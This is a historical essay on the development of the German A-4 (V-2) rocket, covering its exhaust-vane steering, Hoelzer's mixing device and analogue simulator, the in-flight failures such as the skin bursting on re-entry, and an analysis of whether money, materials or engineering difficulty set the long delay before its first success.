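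In between, the group tested a series of models, each 1.6 m long and 20 cm wide. From September 1938 it flew models with peroxide motors, which were built by Hellmuth Walter's firm and gave 265 lb of thrust for 15 seconds. From September 1939 it also dropped unpowered models from aircraft. These weighed 250 kg, over five times as much as the powered ones, so that air resistance would slow them less. Without air resistance, a body falling 6 km would reach about 340 m/s, the speed of sound near the ground. Drop tests were especially useful around that speed because shock waves reflected off the walls of a wind tunnel and spoiled its measurements.

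By 1942, according to Weapons and Warfare, Peenemünde had a wind tunnel that could exceed Mach 4.4, close to the A-4's planned top speed. The October 1942 flight then showed that a full-scale finned rocket could stay on course at several times the speed of sound.

Exhaust vanes can steer a rocket that would be unstable without them, as long as their correcting effect, C₂A₀, outweighs the destabilizing effect of a negative C₁ and there is enough damping. The A-4 still needed fins for its descent because its vanes stopped working when the engine cut off.

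### Vanes in the exhaust

According to Otto Müller's *The control system of the V-2 rocket*, the A-4's designers started from aircraft autopilots. A gyroscope produced a voltage proportional to the error in direction. This voltage passed through an electrical network and an amplifier to hydraulic motors called servos, which turned the vanes.

An aeroplane's rudder works because air is flowing past it. The A-4 started from rest, and Müller says that wind or uneven thrust could have turned the rocket through 90 degrees before air rudders became effective.

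A rough calculation supports this. Treated as a uniform rod 14 m long, the fuelled A-4 has a moment of inertia of about 200,000 kg m². If the engine's 250,000 N thrust points half a degree off line, it passes about 5 cm to one side of the centre of gravity and produces a torque of 12,500 newton metres. Unopposed, this torque would turn the rocket 90 degrees in about seven seconds, when it would be moving at only about 70 m/s.

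The exhaust, by contrast, flows fast from the start. A gas's dynamic pressure, the pressure due to its motion, is half its density times the square of its speed. The A-4's engine sent 130 kg of gas a second through an exit 0.73 m wide at about 2,000 m/s, producing a dynamic pressure of about 310 kilopascals (kPa). Air at sea level would have to move at 700 m/s to press as hard on a vane.

| Moment in flight | Speed | Pressure of the moving air | Pressure of the exhaust |
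|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second after lift-off | 10 m/s | 0.06 kPa | 310 kPa |
| 7 seconds after lift-off | 70 m/s | 3 kPa | 310 kPa |
| 10 km up | 600 m/s (assumed) | 74 kPa | 310 kPa |
| Just before cut-off, 32 km up | 1,600 m/s | 17 kPa | 100 kPa at reduced thrust |

Tsiolkovskiy had suggested steering with a plate in the exhaust in 1903, but it was difficult to make one that lasted a minute. The A-3's vanes were an alloy of molybdenum and tungsten, and the A-5's were graphite. Graphite is much lighter and cheaper than these metals, and hot steam corrodes them. Melting was probably not the reason for the change, because both metals melt at temperatures far above that of the A-4's exhaust.

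Graphite burns away too, which mattered because the servos were weak. If the gas pushes on a vane with 3,000 newtons at a point 1 cm from its hinge, the servo needs 30 newton metres of torque to hold it. If the vane's front edge burns back and that point moves another centimetre from the hinge, the servo needs twice as much. Müller says it took many trials to find a shape that stayed nearly balanced throughout the burn.

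Because the servos were weak, the designers also could not rely on large air rudders. The point where the force acts on such a rudder shifts as the rocket passes the speed of sound, and the designers did not think they could develop a rudder in time that stayed balanced from rest to Mach 6. Müller concluded that the servos had prevented "a really good yaw control circuit".

### Servos that had to be told early

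The servos also had the drawback that the signal set the motor's speed, not its position, so β′ rather than β was proportional to the signal. Aircraft of the time used servos of this type, and the A-4's designers had no other kind.

With such a servo, a signal proportional to the error keeps pushing the vane further out for as long as the nose is off to one side. The vane starts back only when the nose crosses the planned direction, a quarter of a swing too late. Adding the rate of turn to the signal makes part of the vane's position follow the error angle, but this does not damp the swing. Damping requires part of the position to follow the rate of turn, so the signal must also include the angular acceleration.

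That explains why the A-4's steering signal had three parts:

A₀φ + A₁φ′ + A₂φ″

If we ignore the air and any other delays, and count a unit of signal as a unit of vane speed, the rocket is stable when A₁A₂ is greater than IA₀/C₂. If the signal leaves out either the rate or the acceleration, A₁A₂ is zero and the swing grows.

### One setting for the whole climb

According to Müller, the rocket's speed and the air density changed by several orders of magnitude during the burn. The distance between the centre of pressure and the centre of gravity changed by a factor of ten. The designers still found one fixed amplification and one fixed electrical network that worked from lift-off to cut-off, so they didn't need a device that kept adjusting the controls.

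The exhaust vanes are probably a large part of the reason. Their torque depended on the engine, which ran steadily, so C₂ changed far less than C₁. The vanes lost some force as they burned away, but the rocket also became easier to turn as its tanks emptied, and the two effects partly cancelled out in k. The designers also made the steering as strong as they could while keeping enough damping. A strong steering torque makes changes in the air's torque less important.

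A crosswind carries a strongly steered rocket sideways, whereas an accelerating rocket without controls turns into the wind and flies towards it. At some steering strength in between, the two effects cancel. The designers considered this, but their calculations showed that strong steering gave the best accuracy once they included every sideways disturbance. With strong steering, the A-4 never pointed more than 3 degrees from its assigned direction.

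Roll was harder to control than pitch or yaw. The exhaust vanes were several metres behind the centre of gravity, which gave them good leverage in pitch and yaw, but they were close to the rocket's long axis, so they had less leverage in roll. Fins set slightly crooked make a rocket roll like a windmill, and at high speed they can overpower the vanes. The A-4 had to resist rolling because after a 90-degree roll, the vanes meant for yaw would turn it in pitch.

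The designers used one pair of vanes to control both yaw and roll. The vanes moved together for yaw and in opposite directions for roll. Small vanes on the outside of the fins helped but were still too weak, so the designers added trim tabs on the tail. The tabs' control circuit added up the roll error over time, so the correction kept growing until the error disappeared. A simple proportional correction disappears along with the error, so it can't counter a steady twist unless the rocket stays slightly rolled. But adding up past errors also delays the correction, and Müller says the tabs made roll control less stable, though by an acceptable amount.

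### Hoelzer's mixing device

At first, the group measured the rate of turn with an extra gyroscope on each axis. Bronze brushes sliding on wire coils converted the movements of these gyroscopes into voltages. On the rocket, engine vibration kept making the brushes lift off the coils, and the random jolts of current made stable steering impossible, according to Busjahn.

Helmut Hoelzer, an electrical engineer, found a way to do without them. Peenemünde had recruited him from the radio company Telefunken in the autumn of 1939 to work on radio guidance. His system for following a radio beam also needed a rate, the rocket's sideways speed, which he calculated electrically from the rocket's distance off the beam.

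In a recollection that Ulmann quotes, Hoelzer said von Braun asked him how he measured that speed and whether he could use the same method for the rocket's rotation. Von Braun seemed to expect this to take weeks or months. Hoelzer told him it was 9 o'clock and invited him to come back at 6 that evening, which von Braun took as a joke. Hoelzer told the story about half a century later, so the exact hours may be unreliable.

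The circuit relied on a simple property of capacitors, which store electric charge. The current I flowing into a capacitor is proportional to how fast its voltage U changes:

I = C dU/dt

where C is the size of the capacitor. Suppose the main gyroscope produces 1 volt for each degree of error and the rocket turns at 2 degrees a second. A capacitor of 10 microfarads then draws 20 microamperes. Passing through a resistor of 10,000 ohms, that current produces 0.2 volts. If the rocket turns twice as fast, the voltage doubles. A second capacitor and resistor can find the angular acceleration in the same way.

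This method exaggerates rapid noise. A one-degree swing lasting three seconds reaches a rate of up to about 2 degrees a second, while a tremor of only a tenth of a degree, repeated 20 times a second, reaches more than 12. Ulmann says the gyroscope's signal was clean enough to differentiate twice, but the radio signal was so noisy that Hoelzer used only its first derivative. The resistor and capacitor only approximated the derivative, but this was good enough for damping.

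The signal was also too weak to drive the servos, and ordinary amplifiers for slowly changing voltages drifted. The servos would have responded to this drift as if the rocket had turned. Hoelzer therefore converted the signal to an alternating one at 500 cycles a second, amplified it, and converted it back. He did the conversion with small copper-oxide rectifiers that Siemens had introduced in 1934 for radios.

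The finished box, called the *Mischgerät* or "mixing device", combined the signals from the gyroscopes and the radio beam. If ε is the rocket's departure from the beam, the complete steering signal was

E₋₁∫ε dt + E₀ε + E₁ε′ + A₀φ + A₁φ′ + A₂φ″

The first term, which adds up the deviation over time, corrected for steady influences such as a constant crosswind, a misaligned gyroscope or uneven burning of the vanes. Rockets without radio guidance used only the last three terms. A few cheap, light parts had replaced three gyroscopes, which mattered because each rocket could fly only once.

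### A rocket on a swinging table

Hoelzer realized that the same circuits could calculate how a rocket would move. In 1941 he and an assistant used them to build a general-purpose electronic analogue computer, according to *Helmut Hoelzer's Fully Electronic Analog Computer*. The computer represented quantities as voltages instead of digits. To solve an equation of motion, the operator connected circuits that obeyed the same equation and measured the resulting voltages.

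The mathematician Hermann Steuding said his own calculations would be correct without a machine to check them, and told Hoelzer that "machines cannot do this". Hoelzer's supervisor called the machine electrical play and ordered him to get rid of it by the next morning. Hoelzer moved it to a small windowless room instead, and his supervisor forgave him when it worked.

To test the A-4's controls, Hoelzer connected calculating circuits to real parts of the rocket. The circuits calculated how the rocket would turn, and a motor swung a table through the same angles. Gyroscopes mounted on the table sensed the movement and sent signals to a real mixing device, which drove the vane motors. The vane angles went back into the circuits, which calculated the next movement. A model transmitter could imitate the radio beam.

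With this simulator, the engineers could start with a bad setting in the laboratory, watch the swing grow and then correct the setting. In 1937 they had needed four launches to learn much less. But the rotation equation describes the rocket as one rigid body and has no term for the engine vibration that had made the rate gyroscopes useless.

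## Faults that appeared only in flight

Hoelzer's simulator could test how the A-4 steered, but not whether a pipe would shake loose or the skin would split. Neither the theorists nor Dornberger's 1936 specification mentioned such faults. Most of them appeared only in flight, and they are a large part of why the A-4 took 23 months to go from its first success to service.

### The flight record to July 1943

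The first A-4 to fly left its stand at Peenemünde on 13 June 1942 and crashed into the Baltic 1.3 km away. Spaceline attributes the crash to the propellant feed. A roll gyroscope had failed just after lift-off, so the feed may have failed because the rocket was spinning. The second A-4, on 16 August, flew faster than sound, but its nose broke off and it fell 8.7 km from the stand.

The third launch, on 3 October, succeeded. Published figures for the distance it flew vary from 120 to 170 miles. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history, gives the lowest figure as almost certainly correct, and that figure agrees with the 190 km in the launch record.

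The next four rockets did worse. One reached 147 km and another went almost straight up. A third lost its vanes and tumbled, and the fourth lasted four seconds before its hydrogen peroxide exploded. Results improved in the spring of 1943 and then worsened sharply.

| Period | Launch attempts | Rockets that came down more than 100 km away |
|---|---|---|
| June 1942 to March 1943 | 14 | 5 |
| April to June 1943 | 15 | 11 (the distance of one more is unknown) |
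| July 1943 | 3 | 0 |

Dornberger remembered four explosions in a row on the launching pad that July. The launch record lists only three attempts that month, all of which failed within seconds, with one rocket falling on a pump building. He may also have been counting a rocket that crashed on the nearby airfield on 29 June.

One success in the first three launches is weak evidence that a rocket works. If each A-4 had only a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in three launches would be 66%.

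### Dornberger's figures from the firings over land

On the night of 17 August 1943, British bombers attacked Peenemünde. Hitler then ordered most test firing to move out of their reach, and the army chose Blizna, in occupied Poland. There it fired A-4s with live warheads at land targets for the first time. By mid-March 1944, according to a German report cited in *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, the crews had made 57 launch attempts. Only 26 rockets took off, and four reached the target area.

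As rockets arrived from the factory, crews fired up to ten a day. According to Dornberger, the thrust failed in 10% of launches and the rocket fell back on the site. Another 20% exploded on the way up, and 40% flew the whole course without trouble and then exploded two to three miles (3 to 5 km) above the ground. That leaves 30% that arrived intact.

Dornberger recalled these failure figures almost twenty years later, and he is not always a reliable witness. Neufeld, in *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, points out that Dornberger's memoirs omit a meeting in August 1941 at which Hitler called the missile revolutionary. That meeting contradicts Dornberger's story that Hitler took no interest. The figures can be checked against the launch record from Blizna, which covers 171 attempts between 20 April and 30 June 1944.

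| Outcome | Dornberger | Blizna, April to June 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed at launch, on the climb or through bad guidance | 30% | 26% (45 rockets) |
| Burst in the air late in the flight | 40% | 54% (93 rockets) |
| Came down whole | 30% | 19% (32 rockets) |

The record omits the outcome of the remaining attempt. The two sets of figures agree fairly well on early failures, but Dornberger's understate the bursts. By his percentages, 57% of the rockets that completed the course burst before they landed, compared with about 74% at Blizna that spring.

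### A relay and a pipe

The rockets that fell back had a faulty relay, an electrical switch in which a small electromagnet holds a contact closed against a spring. The contact arm and its spring have a natural frequency, and if the engine shakes the rocket at that frequency, the arm swings much further than its mounting. If the mounting moves by a tenth of a millimetre, 100 times a second, its acceleration reaches about four times gravity. If resonance multiplies that movement by ten, the arm moves a millimetre, which could easily open the contact. When the A-4's relay opened, the engine stopped and the rocket dropped with nearly full tanks.

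Vibration also loosened the fittings on the propellant pipes. Pipes that workers had pulled into place were already under tension, so prolonged shaking could loosen their joints and let propellant leak close to the very hot engine. The resulting explosions typically came at a height of 1,200 to 1,800 m. An A-4 gained about 10 m/s of speed every second early in its climb, so it passed through those heights 15 to 19 seconds after lift-off. One rocket fired from Peenemünde on 5 April 1944 exploded after 17 seconds.

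The engineers solved these problems with simple changes, installing sturdier relay contacts and shaping the pipes to fit without tension. Finding the causes took longer because an exploding rocket usually destroys the evidence.

### Why the sea hid the worst fault

Until the raid, the engineers at Peenemünde had fired their rockets over water, along a coast lined with tracking stations. Each rocket carried bags of dye, and the engineers assumed it had come down intact where the dye coloured the sea.

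The distance an A-4 travelled could not show whether it had burst 4 km up or landed whole. At that height it was falling at roughly 1 km a second and had only a few seconds of flight left, so the pieces landed within a few kilometres of where the whole rocket would have. The A-4's ordinary scatter was at least as large. At Blizna, three rockets that burst on 28 and 29 April 1944 came down 254 to 256 km from the launch site, while two that landed whole on 29 and 30 April came down at 257 and 255 km.

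By the same reasoning, the distance flown on 3 October 1942 does not prove that the rocket reached the water in one piece.

### Diagnosis without instruments

Telemetry, the sending of instrument readings by radio during flight, could have narrowed the search. Dornberger said that the equipment was not available before the end of 1943, and that it then covered only a few important points. The launch record mentions a telemetry signal on the first flight, so he probably meant equipment that could report on many parts of the rocket. The early readings showed only the consequences of the first failure. If a pipe splits and the tail catches fire, for example, a sensor in the control section may register nothing until the power fails.

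In January 1944 the first factory-built A-4 to reach Peenemünde's test stand blew up three seconds after ignition. Hartmut Kütchen, the engineer in charge of the stand, complained that they had just spent a million marks on a guess when an instrument costing about as much as a small motorcycle could have given them the answer.

The engineers resorted to testing every component, and then the assembled rocket, under simulated flight conditions. Shaking a weak relay at the right frequency could reveal the fault, but the tests could not reproduce a fall through the atmosphere at several times the speed of sound.

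### A skin that burst on re-entry

Besides the alcohol tank's mounting, the engineers suspected too much pressure inside the tank. They also thought heat might be passing from the skin to the tanks, so they packed glass wool between them. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons* reports that the packing cut the proportion of premature bursts to less than a third, although heat reaching the tanks turned out not to be the cause. The packing may have helped by steadying the skin.

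Small batches could also mislead the engineers. If 57% of rockets burst on average, a batch of ten with no improvement will have four or fewer bursts about one time in five. Engineers who had just modified those ten rockets would be tempted to believe that the change had worked.

From late May 1944 the group measured the temperature at the rocket's tip. Dornberger and von Braun also camped in the middle of the target area to watch the rockets come down. The fault proved to be a weak spot in the curved forward part of the shell. The heat of re-entry softened the steel there, and the skin began to flutter, a vibration in which each bend in the metal changes the airflow, which then bends the metal further. The skin split, air rushed in, and the rocket blew apart.

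The air pressed much harder on the way down than on the way up. At a height of 4 km and a speed of about 1,000 m/s, the pressure of the oncoming air is

½ × 0.82 × 1,000² ≈ 410,000 pascals,

where 0.82 is the density of the air in kilograms per cubic metre. That is four atmospheres, and more than five times the pressure the rocket met 10 km up on its climb. A shell that had come through the climb undamaged could still fail on the descent.

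The remedy was a steel cuff, which the crews called "tin trousers", riveted round the weak section. At the end of August 1944 a launching battery was ordered to fire eighty rockets with the cuff, enough to give a clear answer. The record supports Dornberger's claim that the cuff "improved the situation noticeably", rather than the official history's claim that such a casing could cure the weakness. From September to December 1944, between 30 and 45% of the rockets that flew most of the course at the second inland test range, in the Tuchola forest, burst in the air. The estimate is wide because the record leaves the end of many flights blank. The record also does not show which rockets had the cuff. Two of the eleven A-4s that Soviet engineers launched in the autumn of 1947 still broke up on re-entry.

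The army began its attacks before it had solved the problem. In April 1944 General Metz, who was in charge of preparing the rocket's operations, had reported that the A-4 was not yet fit for war. When a rocket burst, its warhead often flew on towards the target unless the shock set it off. Dornberger therefore reluctantly accepted a less sensitive fuse. Many warheads then buried themselves before exploding, and mostly just left a large crater.

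### A thousand parts

Dornberger concluded that such a rocket was no better than its least important part. Suppose a rocket has 1,000 parts, every one of them essential, and each works 99.9% of the time. If the parts fail independently, the chance that all of them work is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or 37%. To reach 90%, each part could fail only about once in 9,500 flights, and no programme could test every part that often. Removing parts is easier. With 500 parts of the same quality, the rocket would work 61% of the time. This is the arithmetic behind Dornberger's rule that reliability should come from simplicity.

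The calculation only partly describes the A-4, because it assumes that failures are scattered at random among the parts. The weak skin was a design mistake present in every rocket. At Dornberger's failure rates, of every 100 rockets launched, 10 would fall back, 20 would explode on the climb, 40 would burst on the way down and 30 would arrive. Fixing the skin completely would raise the number arriving to 70, while perfecting every other part would raise it only to 43. The engineers were therefore right to concentrate on the bursts, although they needed most of a year to find the cause.

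### Sixty thousand design changes

Dornberger wrote that his group issued about 60,000 design changes between when it thought the A-4 was ready for mass production and the end of the war. He cites a 1951 article by von Braun, so the figure comes only from the two men who ran the programme. If the count starts in the summer of 1943, the average is about a hundred changes a day.

Many of the 60,000 design changes were probably small, such as a corrected dimension or a substitute for a scarce metal, so the number is not a count of faults. Some came from engineers who kept having new ideas and wanted production to wait for them. Dornberger called deciding when to stop them part of the most trying period of the whole programme. Even so, the number shows how little of the A-4 existed on paper in a form that a factory could use. In September 1943 von Braun assured a government commission that development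 was practically complete, but in the middle of 1944 there was still no complete list of the rocket's parts.

The rocket of October 1942 was built in workshops next to its designers, who could walk across the site to resolve a doubtful drawing. The factory near Nordhausen was hundreds of kilometres away, and concentration-camp prisoners did much of the assembly. Petersen (2005), in *Engineering Consent*, says that moving final assembly away from Peenemünde complicated an already difficult transition from experimental to mass production. One engineer, Willibald Feier, recalled that the civilian staff asked the SS guards to reduce the death rate among the prisoners because new workers took a long time to train.

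Tests showed that A-4s failed more often after long storage, according to Spaceline, so the army tried to fire them within a few days of delivery.

The official history attributes the 23 months between the first successful flight and the first attacks partly to technical faults and partly to rivalry and mismanagement within the German government, the raid on Peenemünde, and the chance destruction of a Hamburg factory that made launching vehicles. But it says that premature bursts ended Dornberger's hope of starting the attacks in the spring of 1944. Neufeld also attributes most of the delay to technical difficulty. The army had ordered a production plant at Peenemünde in 1938, almost four years before an A-4 flew, and Hitler's doubts slowed its construction. Neufeld argues that the slow construction made little difference, because the missile was not fit for production as a weapon until 1944.

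## Which problem set the delay

No single engineering problem accounts for the 39 years between Tsiolkovskiy's paper and the A-4's first full success. For most of that time, nobody with much money was trying to build a large rocket. Once the German army began trying, several problems took about equally long to solve, so solving any one of them early would have saved little time.

The problem that "set" the delay could be defined as the one engineers solved last, the one that took the most work, or the one whose earlier solution would have brought the first flight forward. The third definition is the most useful for explaining a date, but it is the hardest to test because it concerns events that never happened.

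### Three tests for a bottleneck

| Problem | First proposal | First working example | A-4 solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling the chamber | Tsiolkovskiy, 1903 | Goddard's jacketed motor, 1923; Sänger's long runs, 1933–34 | Jacket and film; fuel sprays settled in September 1941 |
| Pumping the propellants | Tsiolkovskiy, 1903 | Goddard, on a test frame, 1923 | KSB turbopump, close to its final form in 1941 |
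| Keeping the empty rocket light | Tsiolkovskiy, 1903 | Goddard, 1930 (mass ratio of 2.1 at most) | Mass ratio of 3.3, 1942 |
| Sensing direction | Tsiolkovskiy, 1903 | Goddard, 1935 | Tested on the A-5 from 1939 |
| Measuring speed for cut-off | For aircraft, by 1930 | Mueller's accelerometer, within a few years of 1936 | The same instrument |
| Steering | Tsiolkovskiy, 1903 | Goddard, 1935 | Tested on the A-5 from 1939; Hoelzer's mixing device soon after |
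| Faults that showed only in flight | None | None | Steel cuff for the weak skin, August 1944; only a partial cure |

Goddard had small working versions of the cooling jacket and the pump in 1923, but the A-4's took another 18 years. Steering took 32 years to go from a proposal to a working rocket, then only four more to reach the A-5. Size explains some of this difference. A chamber and its pumps have to grow with the thrust, but a gyroscope can stay the same size, so the A-5 could test control equipment for a rocket many times its weight.

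Which problem engineers solved last depends on the end date chosen. The A-4 launched in June 1942 lost its roll gyroscope and the one launched in August lost its nose, so the last problems before the October success were in control and structure. If the end point is a usable weapon, the last problem was the skin that burst on re-entry. The last problem solved is mostly whatever broke most recently, so identifying it does little to explain the years before.

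The amount of work each problem took is hard to measure, because the surviving accounts give dates but not hours of labour. The turbopump took about six years from 1935 to come close to its final form, and the fuel sprays took four. But a long development may only mean that few people were working on the problem at first.

The third test needs a little arithmetic. A rocket can't fly until its last essential part is ready. If the parts become ready at times t₁, t₂ and so on, and assembling and testing the whole rocket takes a further time a, the first flight comes at

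T = max(t₁, t₂, …) + a

Finishing one part earlier saves time only if that part was the last to be ready, and it saves no more than the gap between that part and the next-latest one. Thiel's team settled the fuel sprays 66 months after Dornberger set his specification. If the pumps had been ready three months before the sprays, settling the sprays two years earlier would have saved the programme only three months, because the rocket would still have had to wait for the pumps.

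The three months are only an illustration. An engine can fly before its designers have settled every detail, so the sprays were good enough by September 1941 at the latest. But the actual dates are close together. Steering is the best candidate for a single bottleneck, because the A-3's failures in December 1937 set the group back 22 months, until a full-sized A-5 flew. Even if the A-3 had flown perfectly, though, the A-4 would still have had no pumps. In October 1940, a pump maker was still proposing a variant of a fire pump.

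Managers tend to produce this pattern because they move people and money to whatever is lagging. The historian Thomas Hughes called a lagging part of a technical system a "reverse salient", a military term for a section of a front line that has fallen behind the rest. In a passage quoted on the blog Rough Type, Hughes wrote that as a system grows, "some components fall behind or out of line" and hold back the whole. Rough Type adds that as engineers overcome each reverse salient, a new one forms, often where they thought they had already solved the problem.

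The idea of a reverse salient fits the A-4 well. The army's engineers had a cooled engine with 1.5 tonnes of thrust by 1937, then had to work on cooling again at 25 tonnes. In between, steering held them up, and after October 1942 problems with the rocket's skin did. But the idea is less useful as an explanation, because a historian looking back can call any part that finished late a reverse salient. The label does not establish how much sooner the rocket would have flown without that problem.

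### How the delay divides

The delay has two parts, before and after the German army first fired a liquid-fuel engine at Kummersdorf in December 1932. Until then, a few individuals and clubs had worked on liquid-fuel rockets, mostly at their own expense. The German state then paid for a continuous programme that led to the A-4.

| Delay counted from | Before the army's first firing | From that firing to October 1942 | Share of the delay before the firing |
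|---|---|---|---|
| Tsiolkovskiy, 1903 | 29 years | 10 years | 74% |
| Goddard, 1919 | 13 years | 10 years | 57% |
| Oberth, 1923 | 9 years | 10 years | 47% |

If we count the delay from Tsiolkovskiy, the main question is therefore why nobody started sooner, but if we count from Oberth, it is equally important to explain why the work took so long once it had started.

The ten years divide again at March 1936, when Dornberger set the specification. A small group spent the first three and a quarter years building small rockets, and the remaining six and a half years went into the large one. Petersen makes the achievement look even faster by counting five years from 1937, when the programme worked out its plans and built its facilities. He also says the engineers had virtually no previous practical knowledge, which undervalues the A-1 and A-2. Starting from 1937 is reasonable for judging how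 quickly Peenemünde worked, but it leaves out the specification and the first search for a pump.

### Who paid for rockets

Dornberger thought the early pioneers had good ideas and even skill, but that none of them had "a financially strong sponsor" or any idea what development would cost. His example is Oberth, who in 1941 knew nothing of the army's work and proposed a single-stage rocket with a range of 200 miles. Oberth asked for $10,000 to develop it. Dornberger put the cost of one finished A-4 at about $38,000, nearly four times that amount.

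Dornberger had a personal stake in this history. When he gave this account in 1962, he was a vice president of Bell Aerosystems, an American aerospace company, and he presented the German army as the far-sighted sponsor and Hitler as the main obstacle. He wrote, for example, that Hitler dropped Peenemünde from the priority list in November 1939. The order, which Neufeld found in the archives, cut the centre's steel from 6,000 to 2,000 tons a month but let development and construction continue within that limit. However, independent figures support Dornberger's account of the pioneers' poverty.

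| Group | Money | People | Strongest engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goddard, 1916–41 | Two main grants, $188,500 in all | Four helpers in a photograph from 1932 | 985 lb |
| American Rocket Society, 1938–41 | Members' money and gifts | Volunteers | 135 lb |
| German army, 1932 | Small sums from the ordnance office | 4 | 660 lb |
| German army, 1937 | Army and air force funds | About 300 | 3,300 lb |
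| Peenemünde, 1943 | 300 million marks over its whole life | About 17,000 | 55,000 lb |

Goddard's first grant, from the Smithsonian Institution, was $5,000, according to Launius and Coopersmith's *The Origins of Liquid-Fueled Rockets*. The aviator Charles Lindbergh later helped him get support from the Guggenheim Foundation, which Aerospace America's *Goddard and the 1920s space craze* puts at $183,500. At Dornberger's price, that would have bought five A-4s. The army spent $120 million on Peenemünde (at the official exchange rate of about 2.5 marks to the dollar), more than 600 times Goddard's two grants combined.

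That ratio is too high for a fair comparison, because the official rate overvalued the mark and the 300 million marks include spending after October 1942. But even a tenth of that sum would be more than 60 times what Goddard had. The 300 million, however, covers only the army's facilities at Peenemünde. Neufeld puts the whole programme, including production, at around two billion marks.

The amateur societies had far fewer resources than Goddard. Winter's *Prelude to the Space Age* (1983) describes how the American Rocket Society depended on free liquid oxygen from a sympathetic supplier. In October 1935 a fragment from one of its test motors broke a bystander's elbow, and the society asked the other spectators to help pay her hospital bill. Its 1938 test stand could measure up to 200 lb of thrust, while the German army's first stand, built six years earlier by a team of four, could take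 3,000 lb. British experimenters also faced a legal obstacle, because the authorities read the Explosives Act of 1875 as a ban on private rocket tests.

Money on this scale also bought facilities that a small group could not replace with patience. A club that can test a motor only on free weekends learns slowly, even if its ideas are good. Peenemünde had its own wind tunnel, oxygen plants, workshops and static test stands, and Dornberger thought the most important factor in its success was having them in one place under one management.

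### Whether the money followed the technology

One could object that the early lack of money was a result of the delay rather than its cause. On this view, sponsors stayed away because rockets were not yet worth funding, and the money arrived once the technology had matured.

The events of 1934 to 1936 give the objection some support. The A-2 flew successfully in December 1934, and in 1935 the air force joined the army in a common rocket programme, which led to the construction of Peenemünde. In January 1936, Karl Becker, the ordnance officer who had started the army's rocket work, told Dornberger that he had to prove his rocket's military value if he wanted more money. Dornberger responded with the specification of that March. The rocket work received large sums only after it had produced a successful rocket on a small budget.

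Becker's office was spending small sums on a technology that was not yet ready. When it began looking into rockets in 1929, it found "more fiction than fact", in Dornberger's words. Two years later, its own liquid-fuel equipment was too heavy to lift itself. Winter says the officers spent a good two years trying to develop an efficient liquid-fuel engine, and were close to giving up, before they turned to the Society for Space Travel and hired von Braun.

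Ripeness also cannot explain why Germany spent so much more than other countries. Dornberger said that when the time is ripe, people in almost all civilized countries work on the same problem, and he named experimenters in the United States, Romania, Russia and Germany. They had access to similar metals and instruments, but their governments differed in how much they wanted a rocket. The Treaty of Versailles, which limited German armaments after the First World War, had not prohibited rockets. Former artillery officers ran the German army in the 1930s, and Neufeld writes that Becker and Dornberger argued, from sketchy information about work abroad, that Germany must not fall behind in a missile race. After 1933 the Nazi government rearmed rapidly, with little regard for cost.

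Weapons and Warfare concludes that such an early move from small-scale research to a massive programme would not have happened without National Socialism, and that the programme is scarcely imaginable without Becker. If so, the timing depended more on politics and one officer's enthusiasm than on the state of technology. By 1938 the army had ordered a factory for a rocket that had never flown, so funding was by then ahead of the engineering.

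Historians disagree about how much the space enthusiasts contributed to the army's decision to fund rockets. The sociologist William Bainbridge argued in 1976 that von Braun and his friends had effectively manipulated the German army into paying for their spaceship. Winter finds no sign of such a plan, and points out that Becker was interested in liquid-fuel rockets before von Braun joined the Society for Space Travel. If Bainbridge is right, persuasive enthusiasts might have secured the money earlier. Winter's evidence suggests that they would also have needed an army with its own reasons to be interested in rockets, which Germany had only from about 1929.

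### Light metals, oxidizers and electronics

Dornberger also believed that nobody could have built a large rocket before the 1920s. He named three things that had become available since then: inexpensive light metals, powerful oxidizers that people could handle, and reliable electronics.

Light metals are the weakest of the three explanations for the delay. German airships already had frames of duralumin, a strong aluminium alloy, during the First World War. The A-4's motor and shell were also steel, so it used less light metal than one might expect. Replacing its aluminium-alloy tanks with a brass oxygen tank and a steel alcohol tank of the same thickness would have added about 420 kg, and the empty rocket could have been about 660 kg heavier and still reached 250 km.

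The main oxidizer, liquid oxygen, was also available early. Carl von Linde had built a machine for liquefying air in 1895, and factories were separating oxygen from liquid air within a decade. But the strong hydrogen peroxide that drove the turbopump was not available from German suppliers until after 1934. Without it, the A-4's designers would have needed another source of gas to drive the pump, such as the small petrol and oxygen burner that Goddard developed in a few months of 1939.

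Dornberger's case is stronger for electronics, and for control equipment in general. Hoelzer's mixing device used rectifiers that Siemens had introduced in 1934, and the A-4's steering motors came from aircraft autopilots. A programme that began in 1919 would have had neither. It could have used mechanical links, as one of the A-5's control systems did, or developed its own parts, as Peenemünde did with valves, but either would have taken more time.

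According to the foreword to Winter's book, rocketry also benefited more broadly from the aircraft industry, which by the 1920s was making great progress in alloys, aerodynamics and light structures. The foreword quotes A. V. Cleaver, a British rocket engineer, who thought that about 90% of the science needed to reach the Moon was known by 1900, but that the engineering and technology were not. His percentage can't be a measurement, but his distinction between the science and the engineering is sound.

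If an army had started in 1919 with the resources the Germans had later, and had needed the same ten years, it would have succeeded in 1929. Weaker supporting industries might have added more years, though nobody can know how many. Five more would have meant success in 1934, still eight years before the A-4. For supporting industries alone to explain the delay between Goddard's paper and the A-4, they would have to account for thirteen years. That seems too many, given how much of the A-4 was based on fire pumps, turbines and gyroscopes that were on the market before 1914.

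### How hard the work was

A shortage of money can't explain the six and a half years after March 1936, because the programme was well funded. Neufeld says that during rearmament, it had few limits except secrecy and technical obstacles. According to *Von Braun*, Mackowski's (2008) review of Neufeld's biography, the staff grew from about 300 in 1937 to thousands, and von Braun was supervising 350 people by the age of 25. The first success still didn't come until 1942.

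Urgent orders at the outbreak of war moved the deadline forward but did not produce the rocket any sooner. The pre-war plan was to have it ready for military use in 1943. In September 1939 the army's commander-in-chief gave Peenemünde a particularly urgent status and demanded the rocket by September 1941. A month later Becker asked for its factory to be finished by the end of May 1941. The rocket entered service in September 1944, between eight and twenty months later than the pre-war plan and three years after the wartime deadline.

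Dornberger blamed the delay on Hitler for withholding support. Neufeld went through the correspondence on priorities and found only three occasions, all in 1940, when the struggle for workers and materials seriously disrupted contracts for important parts. Guidance suffered most, but Steinhoff, who was in charge of it, reported at the end of that year that his division had met its goals in almost every area. Neufeld estimates that the priority struggles delayed the program by a few months at most, and that competition among the many weapons sharing top priority may have added a few more. He attributes the rest of the delay to engineering problems.

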